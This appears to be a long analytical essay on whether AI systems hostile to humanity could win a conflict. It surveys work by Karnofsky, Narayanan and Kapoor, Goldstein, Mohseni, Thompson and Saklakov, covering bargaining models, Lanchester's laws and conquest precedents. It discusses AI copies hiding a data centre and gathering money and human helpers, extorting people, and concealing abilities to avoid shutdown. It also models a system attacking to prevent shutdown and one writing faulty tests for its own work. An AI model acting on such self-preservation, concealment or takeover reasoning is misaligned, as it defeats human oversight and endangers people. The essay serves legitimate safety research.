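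Even copies that agreed on an aim might not gain an advantage in proportion to their numbers. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel would make AI dramatically more capable. Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argued in July 2026 that the difficulty of dividing up work and combining the results might hold back even millions of automated researchers, although AI managers might organise them faster than human managers could.

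### Can money buy safety from attack?

The copies' income might not grow as fast as their numbers. One excellent trader can make a fortune, but a hundred million equally good traders would mostly compete with one another. Li and Bye raise a similar doubt about the whole industry. If only a fifth of the available computing did paid work at current prices, AI companies would earn $2.6–5.3 trillion a year. If their revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, as it has recently, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Unless demand rises faster than that, prices will fall or many agents will have no work. Inventions could bring in more, but a new drug or machine usually needs years of trials and approvals before anyone can sell it.

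Turning money into security is harder still. Somebody else would legally own the copies' property, and that person could keep it for themselves, confess or die. A court could freeze the bank accounts. Criminal organisations manage to hold property despite these risks, sometimes for decades, but mainly by staying hidden or corrupting officials. Few could survive an open attack by a major army. Money would protect a headquarters while governments didn't know what it was, and weapons might protect it later, but the copies would be in danger if they were discovered before they could defend themselves.

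A data centre running a million digital workers could pass for an ordinary commercial one, though it would be too large to hide in a basement. Epoch AI's central estimate implies that in 2025 a million digital workers needed about 70,000 H100s, a common type of AI chip, or the equivalent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts OpenAI's whole fleet at 1.7 million H100-equivalents and 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of that year. At the same ratio, a data centre for a million workers would draw some 77 megawatts, as much as about 60,000 American homes. It would also become easier to hide over time, because the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

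Karnofsky's comparison with small countries is less convincing. Governments hesitate to attack small countries partly because people live there and other states would object. Neither reason protects a building full of servers, unless the copies keep people nearby or threaten retaliation. His point that the danger might remain ambiguous is stronger. Officials might know that a company's AI systems were collecting money and breaking rules without being sure that they were preparing for war, and would find it very hard to decide to bomb a domestic company on a suspicion.

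A government could build the copies' headquarters for them. States that saw advanced AI as essential to their security would have good reason to put it in secret, guarded sites with their own power supply and protection against missiles. If the systems inside turned hostile, they would already have a fortified site, with guards focused on foreign spies. But the site would also be an obvious target for rival governments, which might sabotage or attack it before the systems had done anything wrong.

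## The view that human institutions and control of the physical world would decide it

In all of Karnofsky's routes to a headquarters, AI systems start with something people gave them, such as a lease, a server or a job operating drones. Some writers think this dependence would decide a conflict. They argue that an AI system can be very intelligent and still have little power, because people choose which machines it may use, whether to follow its advice and who keeps the money it earns. The Ezra Klein Show's interview with the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan is titled *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026).

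These writers also expect humanity to use AI in its own defense. People already use AI to write software and find security flaws, and would keep doing so in a conflict. A system far more capable than any unaided person might have only a small lead over people with good AI tools.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor give the best-known version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is the ability to modify one's environment. A model that can find a flaw in a power station's software has a capability, but it has power over the station only if it can also reach that software and exploit the flaw.

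Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people became powerful through their tools, and that AI is one more tool. They therefore see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI.

*Existential and/or Normal Technology*, an account of a May 2025 debate between Kapoor and Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, identifies the relationship between capability and power as the main disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions, incentives and regulations determine how much power a capable system gets, while people who expect superintelligence tend to assume that a more capable system will also be more powerful.

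Narayanan and Kapoor restated the argument in September 2025 in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They argue that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. A system that doubled its abilities overnight would still need access to a network or a laboratory. They add that these limits *should* lie outside the system, and call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction". It is therefore partly a forecast of what would happen if people kept good controls in place.

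The distinction between capability and power is useful, but a system could use its capabilities to gain power. A system that is very good at hacking could steal permissions stored on a computer, and one that is very good at deception could trick people into granting them. Outside limits are strongest where getting round them takes physical work that people can watch, and AI systems still depend on human labour for most such work.

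Kapoor and Narayanan point out in a May 2026 post that a biological attack, for example, requires materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how as well as information. People can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, whether a human or an AI places the order. In Yudkowsky's story, an AI orders the ingredients of a molecular machine online. Its plan would fail if the laboratories screened orders well enough.

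### Are people already near the limit?

Computers play chess far better than people because they can search through so many moves. Narayanan and Kapoor think few real tasks are like this. As a test of this view, they predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, either at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

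Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasting needs fairly little computation. In their view, good teams already get almost everything they can out of the available data, and most of the remaining error is irreducible. Scott Alexander, another co-author of AI 2027, objected that human abilities evolved on the African savanna, where nothing rewarded the best possible forecasts, so people are unlikely to have reached the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that their claim was about what people can do with training, data and tools, not about biology, so better AI also improves the humans it competes with.

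Their case is most convincing for elections, where everyone can see the same polls. In a conflict, the two sides would have different information. An AI system that handled an army's messages might forecast that army's moves very well without being a better forecaster than the generals. Its accuracy would come from access to the messages, as Narayanan and Kapoor's theory implies, but it would still put the generals at a disadvantage.

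Even if the prediction about persuasion is right, AI could recruit many of the human helpers in Karnofsky's scenarios. They would be paid, and taking the money might well be in their interest, at least in the short run, so AI might not have to talk them into acting against their own interests.

### How the view changed in 2026

In their May 2026 post, Kapoor and Narayanan separated their economic argument from their argument about attacks. They expect AI to change the economy slowly, because companies have to build products, reorganise their work and deal with regulation. But an attacker doesn't have to wait for any of this. Attacks succeed or fail depending on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more.

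Software security gives Kapoor and Narayanan some reason for optimism. For years, automated tools that anyone can download have found flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. But in one period of the early internet, 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to put poorly defended schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

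Their point about people who misuse AI applies equally to an AI system with its own aims, which could attack a hospital's computers without waiting for the hospital to adopt AI. Slow adoption therefore protects people in a conflict much less than it protects workers in the labour market.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position again in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace and call institutions "an important source of stability", but they now stress that these institutions need serious reform. They also want evidence on the prospects for recursive self-improvement. A year earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor had said that the AI community was nowhere close to achieving it, but conceded that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if it happened.

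### Short tasks and long plans

*AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (Barak and Edelman, 2022) gives a more specific reason why intelligence might not bring power. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman accept for the sake of argument that someone will build a powerful AI with long-term goals. They dispute a second claim that they think must also hold for humans to lose control: that in several key domains, *only* AI with long-term goals will be powerful. If that claim is false, people can use powerful AI with short-term goals against the AI with long-term goals.

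A goal is "short-term" here if people can judge the result on its own merits, as they can with a bridge design or a piece of software, even if the work takes a long time. Raising a company's value over ten years and taking over the world are both long-term goals. They require planning around many other people, and nobody can be confident that the strategy is good until someone has carried it out.

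Barak and Edelman's central premise is that extra thinking helps less as plans get longer. Elaborate weather models beat simple rules of thumb for days or weeks, but eventually forecast no better than the rules. They expect the same in business and politics, where small events can have large effects and people are hard to predict.

As evidence, Barak and Edelman use cognitive test scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. Men who became doctors scored 1.2 standard deviations above average, and economists scored 1.0 above. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored 0.85 above, members of parliament 0.7 and mayors 0.6. The chief executives earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

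This is weak evidence about AI. Voters and company boards choose leaders for many reasons besides their skill at strategy. The same data show that chief executives of larger companies scored higher, from 0.4 in the smallest group to 0.85 in the largest, so ability may help even in these jobs. The differences between Swedish men are tiny compared with the difference between a person and a superintelligence.

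The comparison with weather is also weak because weather returns to an average, while money, computing power and technology can keep growing for decades. An AI side might not need to predict distant events if it could collect resources faster than its opponents and revise its plans as it went. It could do much of this through short tasks, at which Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel. But humans could use AI for the same tasks, so the AI side would still need some advantage over people with good AI tools.

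### The AI adviser and the AI chief executive

Barak and Edelman imagine two ways to use AI at the top of a company. An AI adviser recommends a decision, such as selling a product at a loss, and explains how it would improve something people can measure, such as market share. An AI chief executive follows a strategy too complicated to explain. The company benefits only if it keeps following the strategy, so the board has to trust the AI blindly. They doubt that a sensible board would do so.

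Critics reply that AI would already be making a company's decisions if managers nearly always accepted its recommendations, even without the chief executive's title. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets even Narayanan, a leading sceptic, as predicting that AI will take over most of the decisions that someone like Apple's Tim Cook makes. The blogger theahura (2026) writes in *AI is not a normal technology* of not having heard a reason why AI could not do any given thing a human can, including managing other AI systems. In his debate with Kapoor, Lifland said that humans would monitor AI only for a brief transitional period, until AI systems could do the monitoring better.

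These replies cast doubt on the idea that institutions are a human advantage. If AI wrote a ministry's reports, chose the options and checked the results, the human minister would have trouble knowing when to overrule it.

### Which premises about training have lasted?

Barak and Edelman also relied on several premises about how developers would build advanced AI, and these have held up less well than the argument about strategy. One was that a system's performance might depend so heavily on data and computing power that it could not improve itself much by rewriting its code. Since then, better software has improved performance a great deal, and cheaper chips explain only part of the rapid fall in the cost of AI performance. There may still be a limit to how much a system could gain by rewriting its code, but this premise is weaker than it was.

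They also expected long tasks to be hard to learn by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives a reward for good results. Suppose that each step has a probability *p* of leading to a dead end, and the reward comes only after *H* steps. The chance of reaching the reward is

(1 − *p*)^*H*.

If *p*, the chance of failure at each step, is 1%, the system completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. It completes a 1,000-step task only about once in 23,000 attempts, so it has very little to learn from. Barak and Edelman concluded that developers would train powerful systems on short-term objectives, such as predicting the next word.

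In 2022, reinforcement learning had worked well mainly in games, but it is now a standard part of training leading models. AI agents can also work on much longer tasks than they could then. In May 2026 Google reported that a few dozen agents had built an operating system for about $917. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues criticised Google's account, but counted the project as part of "mounting evidence" that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. The practical barrier that Barak and Edelman described has proved much lower than they expected.

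This progress does not refute their central premise, because building an operating system is a short-term goal in their sense, however long it takes. People can test the system by running it, and Google gave the agents many thousands of lines of instructions. Nobody can repeatedly test a plan to take over a country. Success at longer tasks shows that AI can keep working towards a goal, but not that it can outplan a government over several years.

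### Would the tools stay loyal?

Barak and Edelman also assume that short-term training will not consistently produce long-term goals unless those goals help with the training task. They imagine an AI programmer that earns a reward whenever its code passes a test. Once in use, it also writes the tests for its later work. It could write one faulty test, accept a low reward and then pass every later test easily. But they don't expect it to, because training rewarded each task separately and never rewarded doing worse on one task to do better on the next.

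In a conflict with AI systems that are already hostile, this premise matters mainly for the tools on humanity's side. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* argued that developers would not stay with short-term training, because if an AI learned to tamper with quick tests of its work, they would start judging it on longer-term results, which rewards longer plans. The commenter also warned that choosing systems by what works could favour deceptive ones, which behave well only because it serves their own aims. Edelman, posting as benedelman, conceded that an AI rewarded for the *predicted* long-term effects of its actions might fall between his two categories, though he thought it closer to the long-term kind.

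Barak and Edelman suggest two safeguards. Developers might extract useful short-term parts from a long-term system, and people could check an AI's work even when they could not have produced it, since checking a solution is often easier than finding one. The second safeguard is still a good reason to trust AI with mathematical proofs and with software that has an exact specification. It helps less with advice about an enemy's intentions, because people may not find out whether the advice was good until it is too late.

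### Society's power and one system's share of it

Katja Grace of AI Impacts raises related objections in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), though she still considers the risk from AI a reasonable concern. She agrees with Henrich that people owe their power mainly to shared knowledge, and applies the point to weapons. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann. Grace argues that we should therefore not expect a system somewhat smarter than one person to invent better weapons than such a project.

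This is a strong objection to stories about a single, slightly superhuman mind. It is now much weaker against large populations of AI systems, which Grace already treated as a separate case. In one of her scenarios, AI does a tiny share of the world's thinking at first and takes decades to do most of it. Li and Bye's estimate for the end of 2027 makes such a long adjustment look unlikely. Grace also guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating.

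Her point about resources has held up better. Money, allies, legal rights and a good reputation all bring power, and many people and organisations hold them. By her figures, someone with an IQ of 130 earns only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average intelligence. AI systems have no legal right to wages, so their good work enriches their owners. Hostile systems could steal or act through human allies, but they would then face the same problems of secrecy and trust that make criminals' property insecure.

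Grace also doubts that AI could do vastly better than people at every important task. Some tasks have little room for improvement, and others, such as long-range weather forecasting, soon become impossible for anyone. But much of a conflict would consist of competitive tasks, and Grace notes that in these a side gains from being slightly better than its opponent, even if both are far from perfect.

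### Humans with tools as the opponent

Grace, like Barak and Edelman, says AI systems should be compared with people who have the latest AI tools. An independent agent might still have three advantages over such people. There may be no tool that does what the agent does, every part of the agent's work can serve its final goal, and it can use its own abilities more smoothly than a person can use a separate tool. She thinks this last advantage matters most in short, fast tasks. For example, being quick at mental arithmetic helps with shopping, but it matters less for a large investment because the investor has time to use a calculator.

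By this reasoning, people with tools could keep up with AI agents in a long research project but might fall behind in a cyberattack lasting seconds. They could respond by letting defensive AI act without waiting for approval, but the defence would then also consist of independent agents that people would have to trust.

Barak and Edelman note that teams of people and computers consistently beat computers alone at chess in the 1990s and 2000s. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, and they presume that the human partners had become superfluous. They would not expect the same in politics, where calculation brings less advantage. Even if people did become superfluous there, humanity would not necessarily lose, because its AI systems could fight for it without human help, provided they stayed loyal.

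In 2022, Grace could still picture an economy in which most AI turned inputs into outputs and few systems acted as agents. Many of the most useful tools are now agents, so a hostile system and the tools used against it might be copies of the same model. She expects people to avoid AI systems they can't trust, which would keep a hostile system out of many important jobs. But the same caution would also keep people from using their best tools in a conflict, because they might not be able to tell which copies they could still trust.

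## The view that the outcome depends on what each side can withhold or destroy

A side that would lose a war can still keep a great deal if fighting it would badly damage the winner or deprive the winner of something it needed. Writers who take this view focus more on leverage, meaning what one side can withhold from the other or the harm it can inflict, than on which side is stronger. People could cut off an AI system's electricity, stop making its chips or bomb its data centres. AI systems could stop doing work that people had come to rely on, or attack power grids. Such threats might decide how much each side ended up with, even if nobody carried them out.

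### Why enemies usually have a reason to settle

The theory comes from research on wars between states. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) began with the puzzle of why wars keep happening when both sides know in advance that fighting will destroy things they value. Both would gain by agreeing on a similar outcome without fighting. An explanation of a war must therefore show why the two sides could not find a deal that both preferred, as well as why one side expected to gain from fighting.

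Suppose AI systems and humans are competing for the world's yearly output, counted as 1. The AI side would win a war with probability 0.7, the winner would control everything from then on, and each side's losses from the war would equal 0.1 of each year's output. On average, the AI side can expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 a year from fighting, and humans can expect 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Both sides prefer any settlement that gives the AI side between 0.6 and 0.8, so humans could keep 0.2 to 0.4 even though they would probably lose a war. If humans could raise the AI side's losses from 0.1 to 0.3, it would accept as little as 0.4.

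Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational enemies might fight anyway. One is that each side has private information about its own strength and can gain by misrepresenting it, so talking may not resolve a disagreement about who would win. If the AI side puts its chance of winning at 0.9 and humans put theirs at 0.5, the AI side will demand at least 0.8 and humans at least 0.4, which adds up to more than there is to divide.

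The other reason is that a side may be unable to make a promise its opponent can believe. Fearon also considers disputes over indivisible things, such as which prince should sit on a throne, but finds this explanation weaker because the sides can usually compensate each other with something else.

### When the weaker side should fight early

Promises are hardest to believe when one side is growing stronger. The political scientist Robert Powell developed this point in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). A rising power can offer generous terms today, but nothing will stop it from demanding more later. The declining power may therefore prefer to fight while it still has a chance of winning.

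In the example, suppose that the AI side's chance of winning will rise from 0.7 to 0.95 next year. It could then get 0.85 a year by fighting, so it would accept nothing less, and humans could expect at most 0.15 a year. Fighting now is worth 0.2 a year to them. The AI side could try to buy peace with a large payment at the start, but it can't offer more than the whole of the first year's output. Over *T* years, humans do better by fighting if

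0.2*T* > 1 + 0.15(*T* − 1),

which is true once *T* is more than 17. Humans who care about the next few decades should therefore fight now, despite a 70% chance of losing. This is a waste for both sides. Each would be better off if the AI side gave humans 0.3 a year forever, but humans have no way to hold it to that promise.

The result depends on how much people care about the future and how suddenly the balance of power changes. Leaders who discounted the future by more than 6% a year would take the payment, however long the time horizon. If the AI side grew stronger slowly, it could compensate humans a little at a time, and war might never be the better choice.

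### Are humans and AI unusually bad at making peace?

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this theory to AI systems roughly as powerful as humanity. He thinks the usual causes of war would be especially strong between the two sides.

The two sides would struggle to agree on who would win. States can count each other's tanks and look back at earlier wars, but there has never been a war between humans and AI. An AI system's scores on ability tests don't show how likely it is to win, and even its developers know little about how it will pursue its goals. This uncertainty need not cause a war if both sides are equally unsure. But Goldstein expects humans and AI systems to reason differently from the same evidence, and many people to be overconfident. Leaders who think of AI as a docile tool may assume they are certain to win and see no reason to bargain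 with it.

Goldstein also expects AI capabilities to grow quickly and sometimes in jumps, which would make promises hard to believe. Some of the most important concessions would change the balance of power. For example, an AI system would become stronger if humans let it improve itself, and weaker if it let humans keep an off switch. States face the same difficulty when they bargain over land with military value, such as the Golan Heights, because whoever gets the land is then better placed to demand more.

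Goldstein's last concern is that a war might be hard to limit. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies often stop at obvious boundaries, which he called focal points, without negotiating them. Examples include a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total war. If one side holds back while the other fights without limits, the first gets nothing and the second gets 0.3. Each side will therefore hold back only if it expects the other to do the same. Human armies can expect this partly because both sides have civilians and cities to lose, but AI systems may have neither.

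This last argument seems weaker than the other two. AI systems need data centres and power stations, which humans could threaten much as states threaten each other's cities. Goldstein himself mentions that the physicist Leo Szilard suggested in 1955 that states publish "price lists" for acts of war. An AI version might match each human city to a particular group of computers. But many data centres are in or near cities, so people could not always attack them without killing their own civilians.

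Goldstein does not apply his model to AI systems vastly stronger than humans. Like a person stepping on an anthill, such a system would have no need to bargain, because the weaker side could do it so little harm.

### Would legal rights give AI a reason to keep the peace?

One of Goldstein's remedies is to make peace more valuable. He and the legal scholar Peter Salib propose in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that AI systems should be able to make contracts and own property. A system could then earn money by trading repeatedly with people, and would lose future trade if it attacked them.

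Matthew Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, defends the idea with the example of an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. If its abilities are roughly human, stealing is a bad strategy because people might catch it and switch it off. If it can own money, it can buy paperclips instead. He adds that a system with no rights has a strong incentive to hide its aims, because people who discover them may modify it or shut it down.

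A commenter on Barnett's essay replied that rights only change which actions the AI is allowed to take, so an AI that can own property still has a reason to break any other rule that keeps it from making more paperclips. Barnett answered that people with very different values usually manage to live together because laws and institutions make crime unprofitable. The commenter thought this works mainly because most people care about following norms, and that if nobody did, it would be very hard to find honest police and judges.

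Letting AI systems own property could also weaken human leverage, because a system could spend its earnings on chips, robots and power stations that make it less dependent on people. Trade would give it a reason to keep the peace at first, but would also help it reach the point where it no longer needs to trade. Salib and Goldstein recognise a limit of this kind and set aside the most capable systems, which "may simply not need anything from humans".

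### How much leverage would humans need?

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, asks whether a peaceful settlement would leave humans at least as well off as they were before AI as AI approaches that point. A settlement can be better than war for both sides and still leave humans much poorer than if they had never built AI, because bargaining guarantees them only what they would get if the talks failed.

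Three quantities matter most in his model:

- **Independence** is the fraction of its productivity that the AI side would keep without human help. It runs from 0 to 1.
- **Cost of conflict** is the output that the AI side would lose if bargaining failed, as a fraction of the most it could produce with all resources.
- **Alignment** is the weight that the AI side gives to human welfare compared with its own goal. With no alignment, it gives people resources only when it gets something in return or avoids a loss.

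Humans may need only a small share of the world's resources to match their earlier position, because AI can make those resources more productive. If it makes them five times as productive, a fifth is enough. Without alignment, a peaceful settlement can leave humans better off than before only if

share humans need < (1 − independence) + cost of conflict.

The right-hand side adds the leverage humans have from what they can withhold to the leverage they have from what they can destroy. Suppose that humans need a fifth of the AI side's output. If the AI side would lose half its productivity without them, their help alone is worth more than that share. At an independence of 0.9, their help is worth only a tenth of the output, so they must also be able to destroy more than another tenth. Once the AI side is fully independent, they must be able to destroy more than a fifth.

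The AI side's capability doesn't appear in the condition because doubling its output per unit of resources doubles both what it gains from human help and what it could produce alone. Capability still matters indirectly, because a fixed amount of damage becomes less important as output grows. Suppose a fully independent AI side could produce 100 units and humans could destroy 25. This would give humans enough leverage to secure a fifth. If the AI side's potential output grew to 250, humans could destroy only a tenth of it, and they would have too little leverage unless AI had also made their resources more than ten times as productive.

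Mohseni assumes that humans will lose their leverage, rather than deriving this from the model. The assumption is that as AI becomes more capable, it will need people less, and the harm people can do to it will shrink relative to its output. AI systems currently depend on people to build and maintain the machines they run on.

Having enough leverage to get a good settlement does not guarantee that humans will get one. An AI side with a strong bargaining position could push humans down to what they would get without a deal, or to the minimum that keeps them working. Also, only people who control something the AI side can't get elsewhere have leverage. If several countries could supply the same chips, the AI side could make them compete until none gained anything from the sale. A coalition that controlled all the chips could hold out for more, but it might not share the benefits with everyone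 else.

Humans could stop AI development while AI still needed them. Mohseni shows that this could be rational even when both sides would gain from continuing, for the same reason that a declining power may start a war. But a policy of stopping any system that proved highly capable would give even systems that meant no harm a reason to hide their abilities. People might then learn very little from tests just when they needed to decide whether to stop a system.

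Once humans have no leverage, their position depends on whether the AI side cares about them. Mohseni calculates how much it must care, on a scale from 0 to 1. If humans need a fifth of all resources and AI is fully independent, the required alignment is at least

0.2*k* / (0.2*k* + 0.63),

where *k* is the AI side's output per unit of resources. This is 0.76 when *k* is 10 and 0.97 when *k* is 100. The exact values depend on the units for each side's welfare, so only the trend means much. The trend comes from the assumption that the AI side's goal is insatiable, so that resources become ever more valuable to it as its capability grows. If it could be satisfied with a limited amount, it would not have to care nearly so much to leave people a fifth.

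### Would a stronger AI take everything?

The economist Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, is more optimistic. He assumes that a superintelligence cares nothing for people and wants something they produce, such as zinc. If people can punish theft without losing too much themselves, the superintelligence will buy the zinc. If it is too strong to punish, it may still choose not to take everything.

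For example, suppose that a superintelligence could seize 10 units of zinc now, but that people would then have so little reason to work that it would get only 1 unit a year afterwards. If it instead taxed them lightly enough to keep them productive, it would get 4 units every year. By Thompson's formula, taxing is better if the superintelligence values next year's zinc at least two-thirds as much as this year's. He expects it to be patient because it could live for a very long time. If people could move some of their production to a rival superintelligence's territory, the local one would also have to limit its theft to keep them from doing so.

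In Thompson's bleakest case, the superintelligence meets people only once and has no stake in their future. People can then produce just enough to live on, leaving almost nothing to steal. If the superintelligence wants more, it has to pay in advance. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome is possible only if people can't punish the superintelligence, they can't escape to a rival, and the superintelligence is impatient.

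All of this depends on people producing something that the superintelligence wants. Thompson argues that they could even if it were better at everything, because it might prefer to use its computing power for harder problems and leave the mining to them. Mohseni accepts that human help would then be worth something, but it might be worth less than people need to live well. Most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared after farmers and hauliers got tractors and motor vehicles, even though the animals could still do useful work.

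Withholding work may also be harder than Thompson suggests, because a superintelligence could threaten people who refused, just as slave owners forced people to produce things that did not yet exist. Thompson argues that a patient slave owner would keep its workers healthy and perhaps educate them. This would be better than extinction, but people living under such a ruler would have lost the conflict, and if they could not reverse its control, the outcome would be a takeover. His model is therefore more informative about how a victorious AI might treat people than about who would win.

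### Could AI have its own reasons for restraint?

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, another economist, Gans (2018), gives a reason why an AI might not seek power. In his model, stronger agents can take everything from weaker ones. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips starts with no power and can gain it only by switching on a separate AI that specialises in acquiring power. The specialist would then be stronger than the paperclip AI and could take its resources. The paperclip AI foresees this, so it never switches the specialist on and has to get its materials by trade.

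The argument applies people's worries about controlling AI to AI itself. It works only if an AI has to create a separate agent, with different aims, to become more powerful. Gans accepts that a single system that kept its original goals as it learned could still take over. A system that worked through copies of itself could too, if the copies reliably shared its aims. Restraint also requires good judgement, and an AI that was too confident it could control the agent it created might make the same mistake people fear making with AI.

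Barnett argues that as people lose influence, harming them becomes easier but also less useful, even for an AI that no longer needs them. Few people today have any reason to fight hunter-gatherers, who rarely stand in their way. But if hunter-gatherers controlled the world's governments, their opponents might have a strong reason to overthrow them.

The comparison is less comforting if AI wants the land or energy that people use. Farmers and states took most of the land where hunter-gatherers once lived, often without seeing them as a serious threat. Barnett considers a similar objection about wild animals, which people harm when they clear forests. He replies that humans, unlike animals, can negotiate and trade, and might enhance their abilities to keep up. He also suggests that AI systems could adopt norms protecting weaker agents, since each might one day be weaker than its successors.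 Mohseni agrees that people would lose nothing if AI could get all it wanted without touching what they have. But an AI with an insatiable goal would want people's resources too, and might outbid them for land and energy.

Negotiation might not protect people much either. The commenter who criticised Barnett's essay pointed out that the settlements Fearon describes can amount to extortion. An AI might offer not to release a deadly virus in return for a large payment, then make the same threat again five minutes later. Both sides would prefer each deal to the attack. As people became weaker, the terms would get worse, until the AI offered them only a painless death. Likewise, in the bargaining example, if the AI side were certain to win and would lose nothing by fighting, it would accept nothing less than the whole output.

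Barnett doubts that people would end up worse off than if AI had never existed, even if AIs extorted them, because AI would create so much new wealth. He thinks people could still have a comfortable retirement. He and Mohseni disagree most directly on this point. Even enormous economic growth might not give an AI that neither needs people nor cares about them any reason to share the gains.

### The confrontation game

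Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, reaches a much bleaker result. In his model, an AI system gets one unit of reward at each step for as long as it runs. People shut it down with probability *p* at each step. The system can remove this danger by taking over at the start, for a one-off cost. Its patience, *g*, is the value it puts on the next step's reward compared with this one's. Peace is worth

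1 / (1 − *g*(1 − *p*))

to the system, while a takeover is worth *g*/(1 − *g*) minus the cost of the attack. If *g* is 0.99 and people have a 1% chance of shutting it down at each step, peace is worth about 50 and a takeover 99 before costs. The system will therefore attack if this costs it less than about 49 units. A less patient system, with *g* at 0.9, would pay at most 3.7 units to escape a 10% risk at each step.

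Saklakov then supposes that people understand these incentives. If the system would lose nothing by attacking, they can't safely trust it, so they try to shut it down first. The system expects this and has no reason to wait. Peace can last only if attacking would leave the system worse off and people know this.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that a takeover always succeeds. If it succeeded only half the time and failure meant shutdown, a takeover would be worth 49.5 to the patient system, even if attacking caused it no losses. Peace would be worth slightly more, so the system would not attack.

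The model also leaves out bargaining. Suppose that people could credibly reduce the chance of shutdown from 1% to 0.1% at each step. Peace would then be worth about 91 units to the patient system, and it would attack only if it expected to lose less than 8 units by doing so. But people would be giving up some of their own protection in exchange for peace, which could be a terrible mistake if they had misjudged the system.

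An AI that values the future more is more dangerous to people in Saklakov's model but less dangerous in Thompson's. People can still shut down Saklakov's AI, so a patient system has more to gain by removing that threat. Thompson's superintelligence is already safe from people, and the more it values the future, the more it gains by keeping them productive. Some researchers have proposed making AI short-sighted so that it has less reason to seek power or resist shutdown, but Thompson warns that such a system might take everything at once if it became powerful anyway.

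## Does better planning beat greater resources?

In the bargaining models, the AI side's chance of winning a war was an assumption. That chance would depend partly on how much good planning can make up for fewer weapons, factories and power stations. Nobody can test this directly, so the evidence comes from military theory, a few conquests and a great many games.

### Lanchester's laws

During the First World War the British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed two simple models of battle, which treat numbers and quality very differently. In one of them, every unit can fire at any enemy unit. If *A* units face *B* units, and each destroys enemies at a rate of *a* or *b*, the losses are

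d*A*/d*t* = −*bB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*.

It follows that *aA*² − *bB*² stays the same throughout the battle, so the sides are evenly matched when *aA*² = *bB*². Under this "square law", a side outnumbered ten to one needs units a hundred times as effective to be evenly matched. If the units are equally effective, a force of 1,000 can destroy a force of 100 and lose about five.

The "linear law" applies when only a few units can fight at once, as in a series of duels in a narrow pass. The sides are evenly matched when *aA* = *bB*, so a tenfold advantage per unit makes up for being outnumbered ten to one. The 1,000 units would lose 100.

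Under the square law, doubling the number of AI copies would quadruple their strength, while making each copy twice as effective would only double it. This supports Karnofsky's argument from numbers, but only where all the copies can act on the same target at once. A million copies trying to exploit one security flaw are more like soldiers in a narrow pass, where only a few can fight at a time. The copies also have no firepower of their own, so if "units" means tanks or drones, humans would start with nearly all of them, however many copies the AI side had.

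Planning doesn't appear in either equation, but a good plan can change who fights whom. Suppose that 75 units attack 100 equally good ones. The attackers lose if they fight all 100 together, but if they fight two separate groups of 50, one after the other, they win both battles and have 25 units left. Lanchester explained Nelson's plan at Trafalgar this way. Dividing the enemy becomes much harder as the odds get worse. A side outnumbered ten to one would have to split the enemy into at least a hundred groups and fight them one at a time.

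Armies usually break or surrender long before the enemy destroys them. Lanchester's equations leave this out, along with surprise, supplies, disease and people who change sides. All of these mattered in the conquests that writers on AI cite most often.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

In 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, discussed three such conquests in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. He was answering a claim he had heard from Katja Grace and others that nobody could take over the world without first having more power than everyone else combined.

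Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and in 1521 he took the capital of the Aztec empire, which ruled several million people. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men in 1532 when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa, whose army of tens of thousands was camped nearby. Afonso de Albuquerque seized Goa, Malacca and Hormuz, ports that controlled much of the trade of the Indian Ocean. He usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers and was heavily outnumbered.

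Kokotajlo warned that he was not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. By the time he gave the talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he had read several history books and had not changed his overall opinion.

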